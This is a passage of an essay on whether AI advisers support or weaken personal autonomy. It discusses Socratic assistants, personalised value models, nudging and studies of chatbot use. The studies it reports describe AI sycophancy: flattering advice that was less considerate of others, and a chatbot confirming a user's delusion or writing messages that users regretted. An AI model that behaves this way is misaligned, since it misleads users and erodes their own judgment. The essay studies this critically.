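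- Other views: it tells her what the main ethical theories imply, and warns her if she is a long way from common sense.
- Her own condition: it warns her that she has just come off a night shift and hasn't eaten.
- Action: once she has decided, it helps her carry out the decision.

Lara later named the assistant SocrAI and proposed that it also help users imagine how other people think and feel, possibly through virtual reality. Lara wants SocrAI to help users understand other people's feelings but not motivate them to help, because that would promote a particular value. SocrAI would have no human or animal form and wouldn't mimic its user's emotions, so that people don't become attached to it or easy to manipulate.

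In 2021 Lara expected such an assistant to be more knowledgeable, patient and available than a human teacher, but slower and clumsier in conversation. Language models have since largely removed that weakness. It is less clear whether people would tolerate its questions. Lara recalls that Euthyphro cut short his conversation with Socrates, saying he was in a hurry. People may resent the questions less when the assistant has no doctrine to teach, but Lara accepts that it will appeal mainly to those who already think an unexamined life is not worth living. Ana went to bed relieved after a few lines of warm agreement. Twenty minutes of questions about what she meant by "too old" might have helped her more, but she might have closed the app before they were finished.

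### Who picks the questions?

Lara argues that SocrAI would be neutral because its designers would give it rules for reasoning well and no views about how to live. Lang doubts that any questioner could be so open, and asks what would determine which questions and objections it raises. An assistant could fairly ask Ana "How will you feel at 60 if you never tried?" or "Who will pay your mother's heating bill while you study?" Neither question recommends anything, but an assistant could push her towards medicine by asking only about regret, or hold her back by asking only about the heating bill.

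Parts of the design already favor some answers over others. If the software warns users who depart from common sense, Ana will have to defend starting medicine at 35 more often than staying a nurse. Lara and Deckers also want it to press people for an ultimate standard that makes all their moral judgments consistent. If it did the same with career choices, it would press Ana to name a single value behind both her wish for a say in treatment and her wish for a steady income. She may not have such a value, and many philosophers think people don't need one.

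Lara accepts that SocrAI is committed to some values, such as respect for evidence and logic. Most people share these values, but they still rule out many positions, so the assistant would do more than give users practice in arguing. This commitment justifies asking Ana for evidence, but it gives the designer no basis for choosing whether to start with regret or with the heating bill.

Still, the objection shows that questions carry values, but not that they control people as much as recommendations do. Ana can answer a question either way or ask why it came up. But a leading question may steer her without her noticing, because it gives her no stated position to disagree with. Developers could test for this by inventing two users in identical circumstances, one leaning towards medicine and the other towards nursing, and counting the hard questions the assistant asks each of them. To pass,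 the assistant would have to challenge both users equally, but it wouldn't have to be perfectly neutral.

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), Philipp Koralus proposes that personal AI systems support open-ended inquiry instead of nudging people towards choices that somebody else considers right. They would ask "catalytic questions while keeping complexity at bay". Most users would welcome this, but someone has to decide which complexities to leave out. Koralus prefers many separate systems to a central one, so a slant in one would affect only its own users. That protection is weaker if many of the systems run on the same model and share its tendencies.

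### Telling and showing

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, explain what people gain by reaching an answer themselves. Suppose Sonja and Rahij are thinking of going for a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja it is raining, or he can point out of the window so that she sees the rain. She learns the same thing either way. But if she takes his word for it, her belief depends on his reliability, and if she finds out he was joking, she loses her reason to stay in. Landes and colleagues call this deference and contrast it with inspiration, which means learning something for oneself. They argue that developers should build moral advisers to inspire people rather than act as authorities.

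One of their reasons is that people improve morally only if they become more motivated to do the right thing for its own sake, and someone can follow good advice for years without this happening. Another is that a source can inspire people without knowing or meaning what it says. For example, two colleagues, Sonja and Rahij, have a running joke that Sonja's statistics are wrong. One day the joke makes her think back over a draft, and she realises that she did make a mistake. This reason also applies to language models, because a model's reply can set Ana thinking whether or not the model believes anything.

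Inspiration can't always replace deference. Most people who know why the sky is blue took a physicist's word for it. Ana will have to trust somebody for the admissions figures, but she can judge for herself whether the responsibility for a patient's treatment attracts or frightens her. A sensible adviser could therefore give her the facts, with their sources, and let her decide how much they matter to her.

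Inspiration can be hard to tell from deference. When Ana reads a fluent argument, she may feel she has seen the point for herself, even if she couldn't have spotted a flaw in it. Landes and colleagues say that deference depends above all on what sustains a belief, which suggests a test. Suppose the assistant persuades Ana that she cares more about having a say than about status, and she hears the next day that it has been giving people nonsense all week. If she still holds the belief because she can remember times when she gave up status to be heard, she no longer depends on the assistant for it.

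### An adviser with two pictures of Ana

SocrAI tests the reasoning that Ana brings to it. Lang's personalised adviser would also use a lot of information about her history, from what she has told it and perhaps from her records. It would build a digital duplicate of Ana as she is now and a second model of her aspirational self, the person she hopes to become. It would then look for the reply that it predicts will most narrow the gap between the two.

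Lang imagines a guest whose generous host serves meat. The adviser may give one answer if the guest aspires to be a strict vegetarian and another if the guest only hopes to think more carefully about food. In each case, it estimates what the guest would tell themselves if they were more like the person they want to be. It makes no claim about whether eating meat is right or wrong in itself.

Sometimes people will reject the adviser's picture of them. Suppose the adviser reminds Ana that she hopes to become a doctor, and she replies that she doesn't. Lang offers three explanations. The model may be wrong about her, her values may have changed, or the model may be right and Ana is denying it, out of weakness of will or because she doesn't know herself well. As a rough guide, Lang suggests that "I never wanted that" points to a bad model and "I no longer want that" to a change of values. Ana's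 case shows how unreliable this guide is. She told her first assistant that she never much wanted to be a doctor, but her diary from age seventeen shows that she did.

Lang calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" and hold to the values its user started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever the user professes now. An adviser that always held on would still be sending Ana chemistry exercises years after she had really lost interest in medicine. One that always followed her would abandon the goal after every bad week, leaving her again with an assistant that agrees with her latest mood.

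Lang uses an idea from Callard's work on aspiration to tell a lapse from a real change. Someone with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert. The two wishes conflict only because there isn't time for both, so the person can weigh them and decide. But a would-be vegetarian who craves bacon is more deeply divided. The taste of bacon counts for nothing from the outlook she endorses, but it counts for a lot from another outlook that she hasn't shaken off. Callard thinks that weighing can't settle this conflict, and that people are weak-willed when they act on the outlook they don't endorse.

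The adviser therefore need not suspect weakness of will when two wishes clash only over time or money. In deeper conflicts, Lang wants it to support the outlook the user has thought through, but not unconditionally. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. An adviser that held Huck to his considered judgment would have told him to turn Jim in. Someone's new values may first appear as failures to live by the old ones, so no fixed rule for choosing between old and new will work.

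The adviser's theory of how values change can't be personalised. If Ana could choose the theory, she could later change her mind about it, and the adviser would need some theory to judge whether that change was genuine. Lang suggests that a company could disclose the theory it uses, for instance by selling the product as a "Callardian" adviser and explaining what this means.

### Co-reasoning, when it works and when it fails

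Lang's answer to the Anchoring Problem is co-reasoning, in which the person and the AI must each give reasons before the AI revises its picture of the person's values. The AI contributes patterns that it has found across months of records. The person contributes what they feel and what has happened to them outside the chat. Lang sketches three norms for these conversations:

- Consistency: the adviser assumes that Ana still holds last month's values unless something has changed.
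- Justification: the adviser has to explain why it doubts her, and she has to explain why it should believe that her values have changed. She doesn't have to defend the new values themselves.
- Burden of proof: a sudden, large and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one with an obvious cause.

The adviser can't forbid Ana anything. It can only refuse to revise its models until it has a good reason. The table shows how this applies to Ana's reply that she doesn't want to be a doctor.

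| Explanation | What would support it | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | The applications on her laptop were her sister's | Correct the model |
| Her values have changed | The old ambition feels foreign to her, and she can say what happened | Accept the change |
| Weakness of will or self-ignorance | She feels that she is letting herself down, and drops the goal only when work is due | Keep the goal and ask what is in the way |
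| Nobody can tell yet | She has no explanation, and the records point both ways | Leave the models alone and wait |

Suppose Ana told such an adviser in January that she hoped to become a doctor, and asked it to keep her to her chemistry course. In March she writes that she no longer wants to continue. The adviser replies that she called becoming a doctor her most important goal eight weeks ago and has missed three lessons since, and it asks whether she is tired or has changed her mind. Ana says she has been wondering about that herself. Last week she shadowed a junior doctor, who spent most of the night on paperwork and carried out consultants' decisions. The adviser asks if the night was unusual. Ana says she asked the doctor that too, and it wasn't. She wants a say in treatment, and says she would be well over 40 before this job gave her much of one. The adviser drops the goal of becoming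 a doctor but keeps in mind that she values having a say, and asks whether she wants to look at other ways of getting it.

This conversation works because either side could have turned out to be wrong. The adviser gave a reason for its doubt, then deferred to evidence Ana had from outside the chat. She also leaves with a clearer idea of why she is stopping.

Suppose Ana sends the same message but can't explain it. She has seen nothing new, and the plan has just started to feel wrong. The adviser points out that she felt like this after her last two runs of night shifts and recovered both times, so it will keep the goal for now. Ana can't think of an answer. She apologises and does the chemistry lesson. But this time the feeling was the start of a real change, and it takes her another year to trust it. The adviser told her nothing false and followed all three norms.

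Some invented numbers show what went wrong. Suppose that when a user suddenly disowns a goal, the chance of a real change is 20%, and it is otherwise a passing mood. Suppose also that 60% of users with a real change can give a good reason for it, compared with 5% of users in a passing mood. If the user gives a reason, the chance of a real change rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.75$$

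If Ana gives no good reason, the chance that her change is real falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.76), or about 10%, and the adviser seems right to hold on. But suppose Ana is bad at explaining herself and would find a good reason for only 10% of her real changes. Then her silence leaves the chance at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.76), or 19%, almost where it began, so it is hardly evidence of the weakness the adviser took it to show.

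Co-reasoning therefore favours people who can put their reasons into words. Lang sees part of this problem and suggests further work on advisers for people who have little insight into themselves or can't sustain long discussions. Lang also acknowledges that people sometimes can't say why they feel differently, and wants the adviser to leave its models unchanged until it has more information. But the adviser would meanwhile keep advising Ana by the old model, which isn't neutral. It could also suspend its advice about medicine and stop the chemistry reminders until she asks for them again.

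### Arguing with a perfect memory

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz replied to Lang in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025). Queloz accepts that co-reasoning treats the two sides alike in principle, but argues that they don't have equal power. In a passage Lang quotes, Queloz imagines the adviser telling its user that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions" and that today's view is an outlier. The adviser may be wrong, but few people could easily resist it.

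Lang agrees that such evidence would be hard to resist, and thinks it should be. If 30 friends and relatives all told Ana that her new attitude was out of character, she ought to take them seriously. She ought to take the pattern just as seriously if she found it herself in a journal.

Comparing the adviser with friends makes it look better than it is. Thirty people have watched Ana in different places and formed their opinions partly independently, whereas the adviser is one system reading one record. Some of the 132 entries in that record may be answers to the adviser's own questions, such as how excited she was about medicine that week. Ana can also ask her sister what she remembers, but she can't assess the 132 entries unless the adviser shows them to her with their dates and circumstances.

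The number is also weaker evidence than it seems. On the first day of any real change of mind, everything in the record supports the old view, so the adviser would find 132 earlier statements of enthusiasm whether Ana had changed or was only tired. The adviser would learn more from how her earlier doubts ended. If she had turned against medicine six times and gone back to it within a week each time, she would have reason to wait a week before quitting the course.

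Queloz also worries about who owns the adviser. He puts protection from domination ahead of helping people reach their aspirations, following the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought liberal societies should prevent the worst evils before pursuing the greatest goods. Queloz also wants the public to be able to contest the norms an adviser follows. Lang accepts both demands, with some reservations about how far democratic control should go, but relies mainly on preventing the adviser from taking in information from anyone except its user.

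Queloz and Lang disagree more sharply about politics. Queloz fears that personalised advice will turn injustices into private problems for people to solve by improving themselves. An adviser might treat the effects of the teacher's remark and Ana's parents' lack of money as her own lack of confidence, and give her exercises to overcome it. Queloz therefore wants advisers to recognise civic burdens that can't be personalised. Lang answers that personalised advice doesn't have to ignore politics, because a user with political aspirations would get help with those. An adviser that pressed Queloz's outlook on everyone would no longer be personalised.

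Lang's answer works for people who already see their situation in political terms. Someone who has never thought of it that way would hear only about confidence. But the adviser could ask Ana whether that teacher had told other girls at her school the same thing, which would let her see that the problem wasn't only hers without telling her what to think.

### Trials of chatbots that disagree

Researchers have tested simpler kinds of challenge. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to have either 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no conversations at all. All three AIs ran on GPT-4o. They made the challenging one by adding a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions. They also chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help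 somebody.

People who talked with the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than those who talked with the challenging one. They also felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful, felt more understood and were more inclined to act on the advice. That last result isn't reassuring, because the sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people than that of the other versions.

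In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering users a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough to solve sycophancy. That seems right, but more than two in five people chose a different version after trying the sycophantic one, so offering a choice would still help many users.

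Steve Rathje and colleagues ran experiments, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, in which people discussed political subjects such as gun control with a chatbot that validated their opinions, one that questioned them, or one with no special instructions. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. They found that the questioning chatbot left people less extreme and less certain, while the validating one had the opposite effect. People also considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the questioning one highly biased. The changes in opinion came from one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came from validation. This suggests that a developer could keep much of the chatbot's warmth and still supply the facts on the other side.

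How an AI disagrees also matters. *Designed to Agree*, a newsletter article, reports two experiments in which 1,035 American adults discussed a deeply held political position with a chatbot that challenged it. One version was blunt. Another hedged its claims and acknowledged the person's view, and a third also paraphrased what people said and asked them questions. People who talked to the third version became less extreme and less hostile towards those who disagreed with them, and showed more intellectual humility.

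None of this shows that challenge makes people more autonomous. People who become less certain may have noticed a weakness in their reasons, or they may only have lost confidence. Someone who becomes more moderate may have reconsidered or drifted towards the chatbot's default. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could ask people a month later to explain their position and answer a new objection without the chatbot, and compare them with people who had heard only agreement. The chatbots in these trials also argued against people's beliefs even when those beliefs were well founded. A Socratic assistant would challenge Ana less when her reasons were good, and Lang's adviser would challenge her only when what she said didn't fit the information it had about her.

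### Do people want a recommendation at all?

Wiesenfeld and Nov asked people what kind of advice they would want about health and money. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred to get only information from an AI, but information with a recommendation from a human expert.

This seems to favour advisers that leave the conclusion to the user, but what people say they want may be a poor guide to what they will use. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI* quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov, who point out that many people already use AI agents that make decisions for them. They also cite research in which people were much more willing to follow advice from a human than from an AI, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers gave the AI human-like qualities. That finding supports Lara's case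 for a plain assistant without a face or feelings.

Someone who wants only the facts may also not want an assistant to ask why those facts matter. Ana could reasonably want entry requirements on Monday, hard questions on Saturday and, after three months of both, a frank opinion that she is free to ignore. An assistant that still refused to give one would be putting its designer's idea of autonomy ahead of hers.

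### What developers ask of their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards for how their models should treat people's opinions. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should not flatter people or try to make them rely on it. It should give its honest assessment even when this is unwelcome, and be tactful without being "dishonestly diplomatic". It should also encourage independent thinking, offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that a small push could affect a whole society. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, much as Frankfurt accepts desires that a person wants to have. For example, a user who wants working code may not want to learn programming.

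In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. The facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. When people ask for criticism of their ideas, the model should act as a "firm sounding board" and not hand out praise. OpenAI also forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and says selective emphasis can count as steering.

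Both companies thus reject an assistant that only echoes the user and one that covertly persuades them. Anthropic puts more weight on the user's long-term interests, which gives Claude more reason to speak up but also more room to become paternalistic, which the constitution warns against. OpenAI relies more on keeping the model's own aims out of the conversation. That rules out deliberate steering, but it doesn't determine which of two fair questions a model should ask. Both documents are public, so people can criticise them. This partly meets Queloz's demand that the public be able to contest an adviser's norms, though the companies still decide what to change.

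These documents describe what the companies want, and their models don't always comply, as Anthropic's own finding of sycophancy in relationship advice shows. But even an assistant that followed either document perfectly would have to use its judgment with Ana. It clearly should correct her belief that she is too old. Whether it should also question her claim that she never much wanted to be a doctor is harder to say, because it should respect her account of herself but also support her independent thinking. Asking her a single question that she can easily dismiss seems to do both. Neither document requires the assistant to remember her answer and hold her to it months later, as Lang's adviser would.

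## Does relying on AI advice weaken a person's self-direction?

Suppose Ana has an excellent assistant that doesn't flatter her, gets its facts right and has a fair idea of what she cares about. She begins to ask it about other things too, such as whether to take an extra shift, what to write to her sister and whether she was too sharp with a colleague. The answers usually suit her. Two years later, she rarely decides anything without asking it first. No single answer imposed someone else's values on her, but the habit of asking may still have weakened her self-direction.

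### Letting a book think for you

Kant made the best-known version of the complaint that relying on advice weakens self-direction in his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* He calls people immature when they can't use their own understanding without someone else's guidance, and he blames them for it when they lack courage rather than intelligence. His examples are a book that understands things for him, a spiritual adviser who acts as his conscience and a doctor who decides what he eats. "I need not think, so long as I can pay," he writes. Kant doesn't claim that the book or the doctor is wrong, so his complaint would apply even if their advice were perfect.

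He also explains why the habit lasts. Self-appointed guardians tell people that walking alone is dangerous, although a few falls would teach them how to do it. People who have never tried grow fond of being led and eventually can't manage by themselves.

*Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, distinguishes not really thinking from thinking under someone else's direction, which Kant's definition treats as one condition. Someone who adopts a doctor's conclusion without seeing the reasons isn't really thinking about their diet, just as a toddler in a baby walker isn't really walking. A child on leading strings does walk, but an adult steers from behind. Ana is like the toddler when she applies for a course because the assistant named it, and more like the child on strings when she reasons carefully through questions that the assistant picked. The chapter also calls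 Kant's blanket objection to paying experts "too drastic", since it is efficient to divide up intellectual work, but his objection to letting someone else act as our conscience holds up better.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill writes that people who let the world choose their plan of life need no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation". He grants that such a person might be guided onto a good path and kept out of harm, but asks what they would be worth as a human being. He also imagines machines in human form that build houses, try court cases and say prayers, and thinks it would be a loss to exchange people for them.

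Mill claims that choosing for oneself is part of a good human life, whatever the results. He also claims that judgment, like a muscle, grows with use and weakens without it. Experiments can test the second claim, but they can't refute the first, because Mill would object to Ana's habit even if it didn't weaken her judgment.

### Choosing whom to trust

Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy requires that people come to endorse their motives independently, but he thinks that relying on others can be a form of self-government. *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) gives the example of Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders so that he can hear the Sirens and survive. He loses his liberty while he is tied up, but the crew is carrying out his own plan. Dworkin also points out that nobody would be autonomous if autonomy required working out everything alone,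 because nobody has the time or knowledge to do that.

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* that people can have good reason to obey an authority when they would follow their existing reasons better by obeying than by deciding for themselves. If an AI assistant is better than Ana at choosing a pension that suits her aims, she follows her own reasons more closely by taking its recommendation. But Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

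This reply to Kant and Mill is convincing when someone has chosen whom to trust. Odysseus decided once, for a clear purpose, and the arrangement ended once the ship passed the island. Ana began by asking the assistant about admissions figures and gradually came to consult it about everything, without ever deciding to. Kant allows people to postpone thinking for themselves for a limited period, but not to give it up permanently.

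Whether Ana still governs her life also depends on how much of each decision she makes herself. The table divides a decision into steps and shows who typically takes each one.

| Step | Ana takes advice | Ana defers | Ana delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that there is something to decide | Ana | Ana | Ana at first, later perhaps the system |
| Finding the facts | Both | Mostly the assistant | The system |
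| Weighing them against what she cares about | Ana | The assistant | The system |
| Settling on an option | Ana | Ana, by accepting the verdict | The system |
| Acting | Ana | Ana | The system |
| Checking how it went | Ana | Ana, if she thinks of it | Ana, if the system reports back |

Taking advice and deferring to it differ mainly in who weighs the options, which an observer can't see. Someone who replies "Thanks, I'll apply" may have thought hard all evening or not at all. Delegating a task can also leave a person more self-directed than deferring does. If Ana compares three courses, chooses one and lets the system fill in the forms, she has made more of the decision herself than if she accepts the system's recommendation without knowing why and fills in every form herself.

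### Which decisions lose something

T. M. Scanlon's "The Significance of Choice" (1988) helps explain why we lose nothing by delegating some decisions, while delegating others seems a waste. Scanlon gives three reasons for wanting to choose for oneself.

- Choosing is often the best way to get what one wants. A diner usually knows better than the waiter which dish will please them.
- A choice can express something about the chooser. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even if an expert shopper would find a better one, because the present is meant to reflect his feelings about her.
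- Being allowed to choose can be a mark of standing. Where adults normally decide a matter for themselves, having someone else decide it can suggest that they aren't competent.

If Ana wants the fastest bus to the hospital, only the first of these reasons applies, and it stops applying once an app has more accurate timetable information than she does. The assistant may write a more graceful apology to a colleague than Ana would, but the colleague wants to know what Ana thinks she did wrong, and can't learn that from a text Ana didn't think about. All three reasons apply to retraining. Ana has some knowledge of what would suit her, the choice will express what she cares about, and she would have grounds to complain if her hospital let software pick which nurses should try for more advanced roles, even if it picked well.

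People can get help and still express themselves. Someone who asks a shop assistant for ideas can still express something through the present they choose, provided the final choice reflects their own thoughts. People lose the value that Scanlon describes much more through deference and delegation than through advice.

Scanlon explains why people value choosing, but someone can knowingly give up a valuable choice. If Ana decides that she hates writing letters and lets the assistant write them all, Dworkin could still call her autonomous, though her sister might reasonably miss the old letters.

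### Is it enough that you can refuse?

Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudging, is more optimistic. A nudge changes how people choose without removing any option, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan but lets them leave. In *Brave new world?* (2025) and *Liberal AI* (2026), he proposes "choice engines", AI systems that would help consumers make decisions by supplying missing information and correcting for biases that lead people to make choices that harm them later.

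Suppose Ana is about to take a student loan with low payments now and very high ones later. An AI choice engine could show her the total cost of each loan and list the cheaper one first. It could still offer the other loan, because she might have a good reason to want low payments now, such as helping her mother. Sunstein argues that because people care about different things, they should keep a high degree of freedom even when their choices have such costs. Personalisation would help the engine respect those differences. He also warns that choice engines may have their own biases, including some that humans don't share, and that companies could use the engines to exploit people, so he wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

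The proposal is hard to dismiss, because without the engine Ana would choose from the lender's website, which also lists one loan first. Sunstein has long argued that nobody can avoid such influences, since every form has some default.

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus argues that even if a default on a form is unavoidable, this doesn't justify a system that deliberately steers people in every area of life. An old town has a layout, but that doesn't mean somebody planned it or that a planner may now redraw it at will. Koralus also points out that large framing effects are hard to find and that some shrink with experience.

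Koralus mainly argues that people's ability to learn and adjust matters more than any particular result, because circumstances change. Prices and scientific knowledge come from many people who try things, see what happens and adjust, with nobody in charge. Pensions are the main example. When employers promised a fixed pension based on final salary, workers could sensibly ignore the subject. As those schemes became rarer, people who had never had to plan for retirement needed to start. Default enrolment solved part of the problem, but it also excused people from learning about investment, so they may be just as unprepared the next time conditions change.

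An AI that helps with everything could have this effect well beyond pensions. Most nurses who ask about medical school might use the same few assistants, which might usually recommend becoming a nurse practitioner instead. This may be good advice for most of them, but fewer nurses would then try medicine at 35. Later advice would rest on fewer and older accounts from nurses who had tried it, and Ana might follow a sensible recommendation that nobody had tested for ten years.

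Koralus also thinks that personalised steering is harder to challenge. When everyone sees the same warning on a sugary drink, they can argue about whether the government should put it there, but when each person gets a different message, nobody knows what the others are seeing.

One objection to Koralus is that markets and science themselves depend on a great deal of deference. A baker doesn't need to know why wheat has become expensive, and a chemist trusts measurements that other people made. A choice engine might also learn from a million users faster than any of them could learn alone. Koralus's argument is strongest when a few systems give everyone similar advice and nobody checks the results, and much weaker when people use many different systems and report back on the results.

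Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* more directly disputes that the freedom to refuse advice is enough to protect self-direction. Sunstein's engines are meant to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias, which requires classifying some preferences as biases. If Ana prefers a long lunch with friends to an hour of overtime, an engine could treat this as weak self-control or as a value. The essay also describes a ratchet in which Ana defers because the engine chooses better than she does, then gets less practice at choosing and has more reason to defer. She can always opt out, but eventually she may have no judgment of her own to fall back on.

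Some invented numbers show how this could happen without anyone noticing. Suppose that Ana alone gets 70% of a certain kind of decision right, and the assistant gets 80% right. At first she catches half of its mistakes and never overrules it wrongly. Together they are right this often:

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$$

After years of accepting the AI's answers, which she was always free to refuse, she catches only one in ten of its mistakes, and together they get 82% right. This is still better than she did alone, so her life seems to be going well. Then the company replaces the model with a cheaper one that is right only 60% of the time. If she had kept her old ability to catch mistakes, they would still get 80% right. Instead they get 64%, which is worse than she once did alone.

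She therefore needs both the freedom to refuse, so that she can act on a doubt, and the ability to notice when something is wrong. How far this ability declines is an empirical question, and the essay generalizes too quickly from a few decisions to all of them. Choosing car insurance may do little to train anyone's judgment about careers, and someone who lets an AI choose the insurance may even have more time to think about medicine.

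### What people ask for

To answer this, we first need to know how often people ask AI for judgments. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, sorted personal requests to chatbots by whether the person asks for a verdict or for help reaching one. They call asking for a verdict "oracle" use, after the oracle at Delphi. The examples below are requests Ana might make.

| Task | Oracle request | Request for help in thinking |
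|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Why did I give up on medicine?" | "What are some reasons people give up an early ambition?" |
| Judging right and wrong | "Is it selfish to study while my mother needs money?" | "How might different people see this?" |
| Choosing what to do | "Should I apply this year?" | "What are my options this year?" |
| Expressing oneself | "Write to my sister and tell her I'm applying." | "Make my letter to her a bit warmer." |

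Another model did the sorting. It agreed with each of two human experts on just over 70% of a test sample, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. The researchers used this model to sort about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, and then 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026.

In the public collections, more than 90% of requests about understanding people or judging right and wrong were oracle requests, compared with about 45% of requests about choosing what to do. The higher figure partly reflects how people normally talk. Someone who shows a friend a text message usually asks "Is she upset?" rather than "What are a few ways to read this?", but may still want to hear several readings.

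In a separate experiment, 520 participants who were facing a decision discussed it with a partner labelled as either an AI or another person, though both were language models. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages to the partner labelled as an AI and 11% of messages to the one labelled as human. The researchers had told the model labelled as human to behave like a human participant, so its replies may explain some of the gap.

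In the donated messages, the odds that an individual's personal question was an oracle request rose by about 40% a year. Someone who began with oracle requests as half of their personal questions would be at about 58% a year later. But oracle requests did not significantly increase as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the AI to write personal texts for them less often. The overall oracle share also did not change significantly in WildChat, the larger public collection, which covers April 2023 to May 2024. The clearest increase was in quantity, as the 52 donors sent about twice as many messages each year and their oracle requests more than doubled.

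The donors didn't know their own habits well. Before seeing the analysis, only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common type of request. They tended to overestimate how often they asked for help in thinking and underestimate how often they asked for answers. Some of this may be because they interpreted the categories differently from how the sorting model applied them. Afterwards, 51 accepted the analysis as accurate, and about two thirds expressed surprise. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" While 23 said they used AI too much, 25 said they used it about as much as they wanted to. When asked what they would change, 19 said they meant to use AI less as an oracle, but the study didn't track what the donors did next.

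Cheng and colleagues also checked whether sycophancy was linked to oracle requests in chats from the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. These requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic AI, 4.4% to the balanced one and 5.5% to the one that challenged people, so flattery can't fully explain the differences. Perhaps people who get verdicts ask for more of them, whether or not they are welcome. The three groups did not differ in how their rates changed during the trial, so there is no sign that sycophancy made the rate of oracle requests grow faster.

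The study measures requests, so it doesn't show whether people followed the answers or became less able to do without them. Ana may ask "Should I apply?" and then spend an hour arguing with the reply. She might also feel disappointed when it tells her to stay a nurse, and realize that she wants to apply. People sometimes use a coin toss this way, and the researchers cite evidence that reactions to the toss reflect what people already preferred. They add that oracles were vague, which left people to interpret the answer themselves, whereas a chatbot gives a specific, confident answer with reasons, which makes it easier to accept without thinking further.

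### Conversations that went wrong

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in people's conversations with AI. Using software that kept individual chats private, they examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs or their actions don't fit their values. Since a chat rarely reveals someone's real values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A model graded each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe", and its grade was within one level of the human raters' grade more than 95% of the time.

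| What could go wrong | A severe case | How often severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type, while the figure for education and career was below 1%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. That is only slightly reassuring for Ana, because much of the education and career category may be homework and job applications.

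In a small number of chats, the harm seemed to have already happened. About 1 in 2,100 contained signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and about 1 in 5,600 contained signs that someone had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some people had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, and regretted it almost at once. The summary of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me", which is the loss Scanlon describes in his example of the anniversary present. These signs appear only if people come back and mention what happened, so the real rates are probably higher.

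These users typically asked Claude "what should I do?" or "write this for me" without being tricked into it. Claude complied, and they rarely pushed back. This resembles Kant's picture of people who find it convenient to be led. But many of these users were in trouble. Severe distress or crisis appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, and disempowerment was more likely in those conversations. Kant's explanation, laziness and cowardice, fits poorly when someone asks a chatbot what to do because they are in severe distress.

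User ratings can't be used to identify the problem reliably. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their values or taken on judgments that weren't theirs, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because they still believed it. A company that trained its models on these ratings alone would therefore reward some of the most harmful conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change how common such answers were.

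In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether changes in how people use AI, changes in who left ratings, or newer models contributed to the increase.

The study is a poor test of a habit like Ana's, because Sharma and colleagues rate each conversation separately. If she asks one sensible question a day for two years, each conversation might be rated as mildly disempowering or not disempowering. They also deliberately measure outcomes rather than abilities. In their example, a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without being disempowered. They would count such a loss only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, sense what matters or act on it. Weighing up one's own life seems to be such a skill.

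### Do the skills decline?

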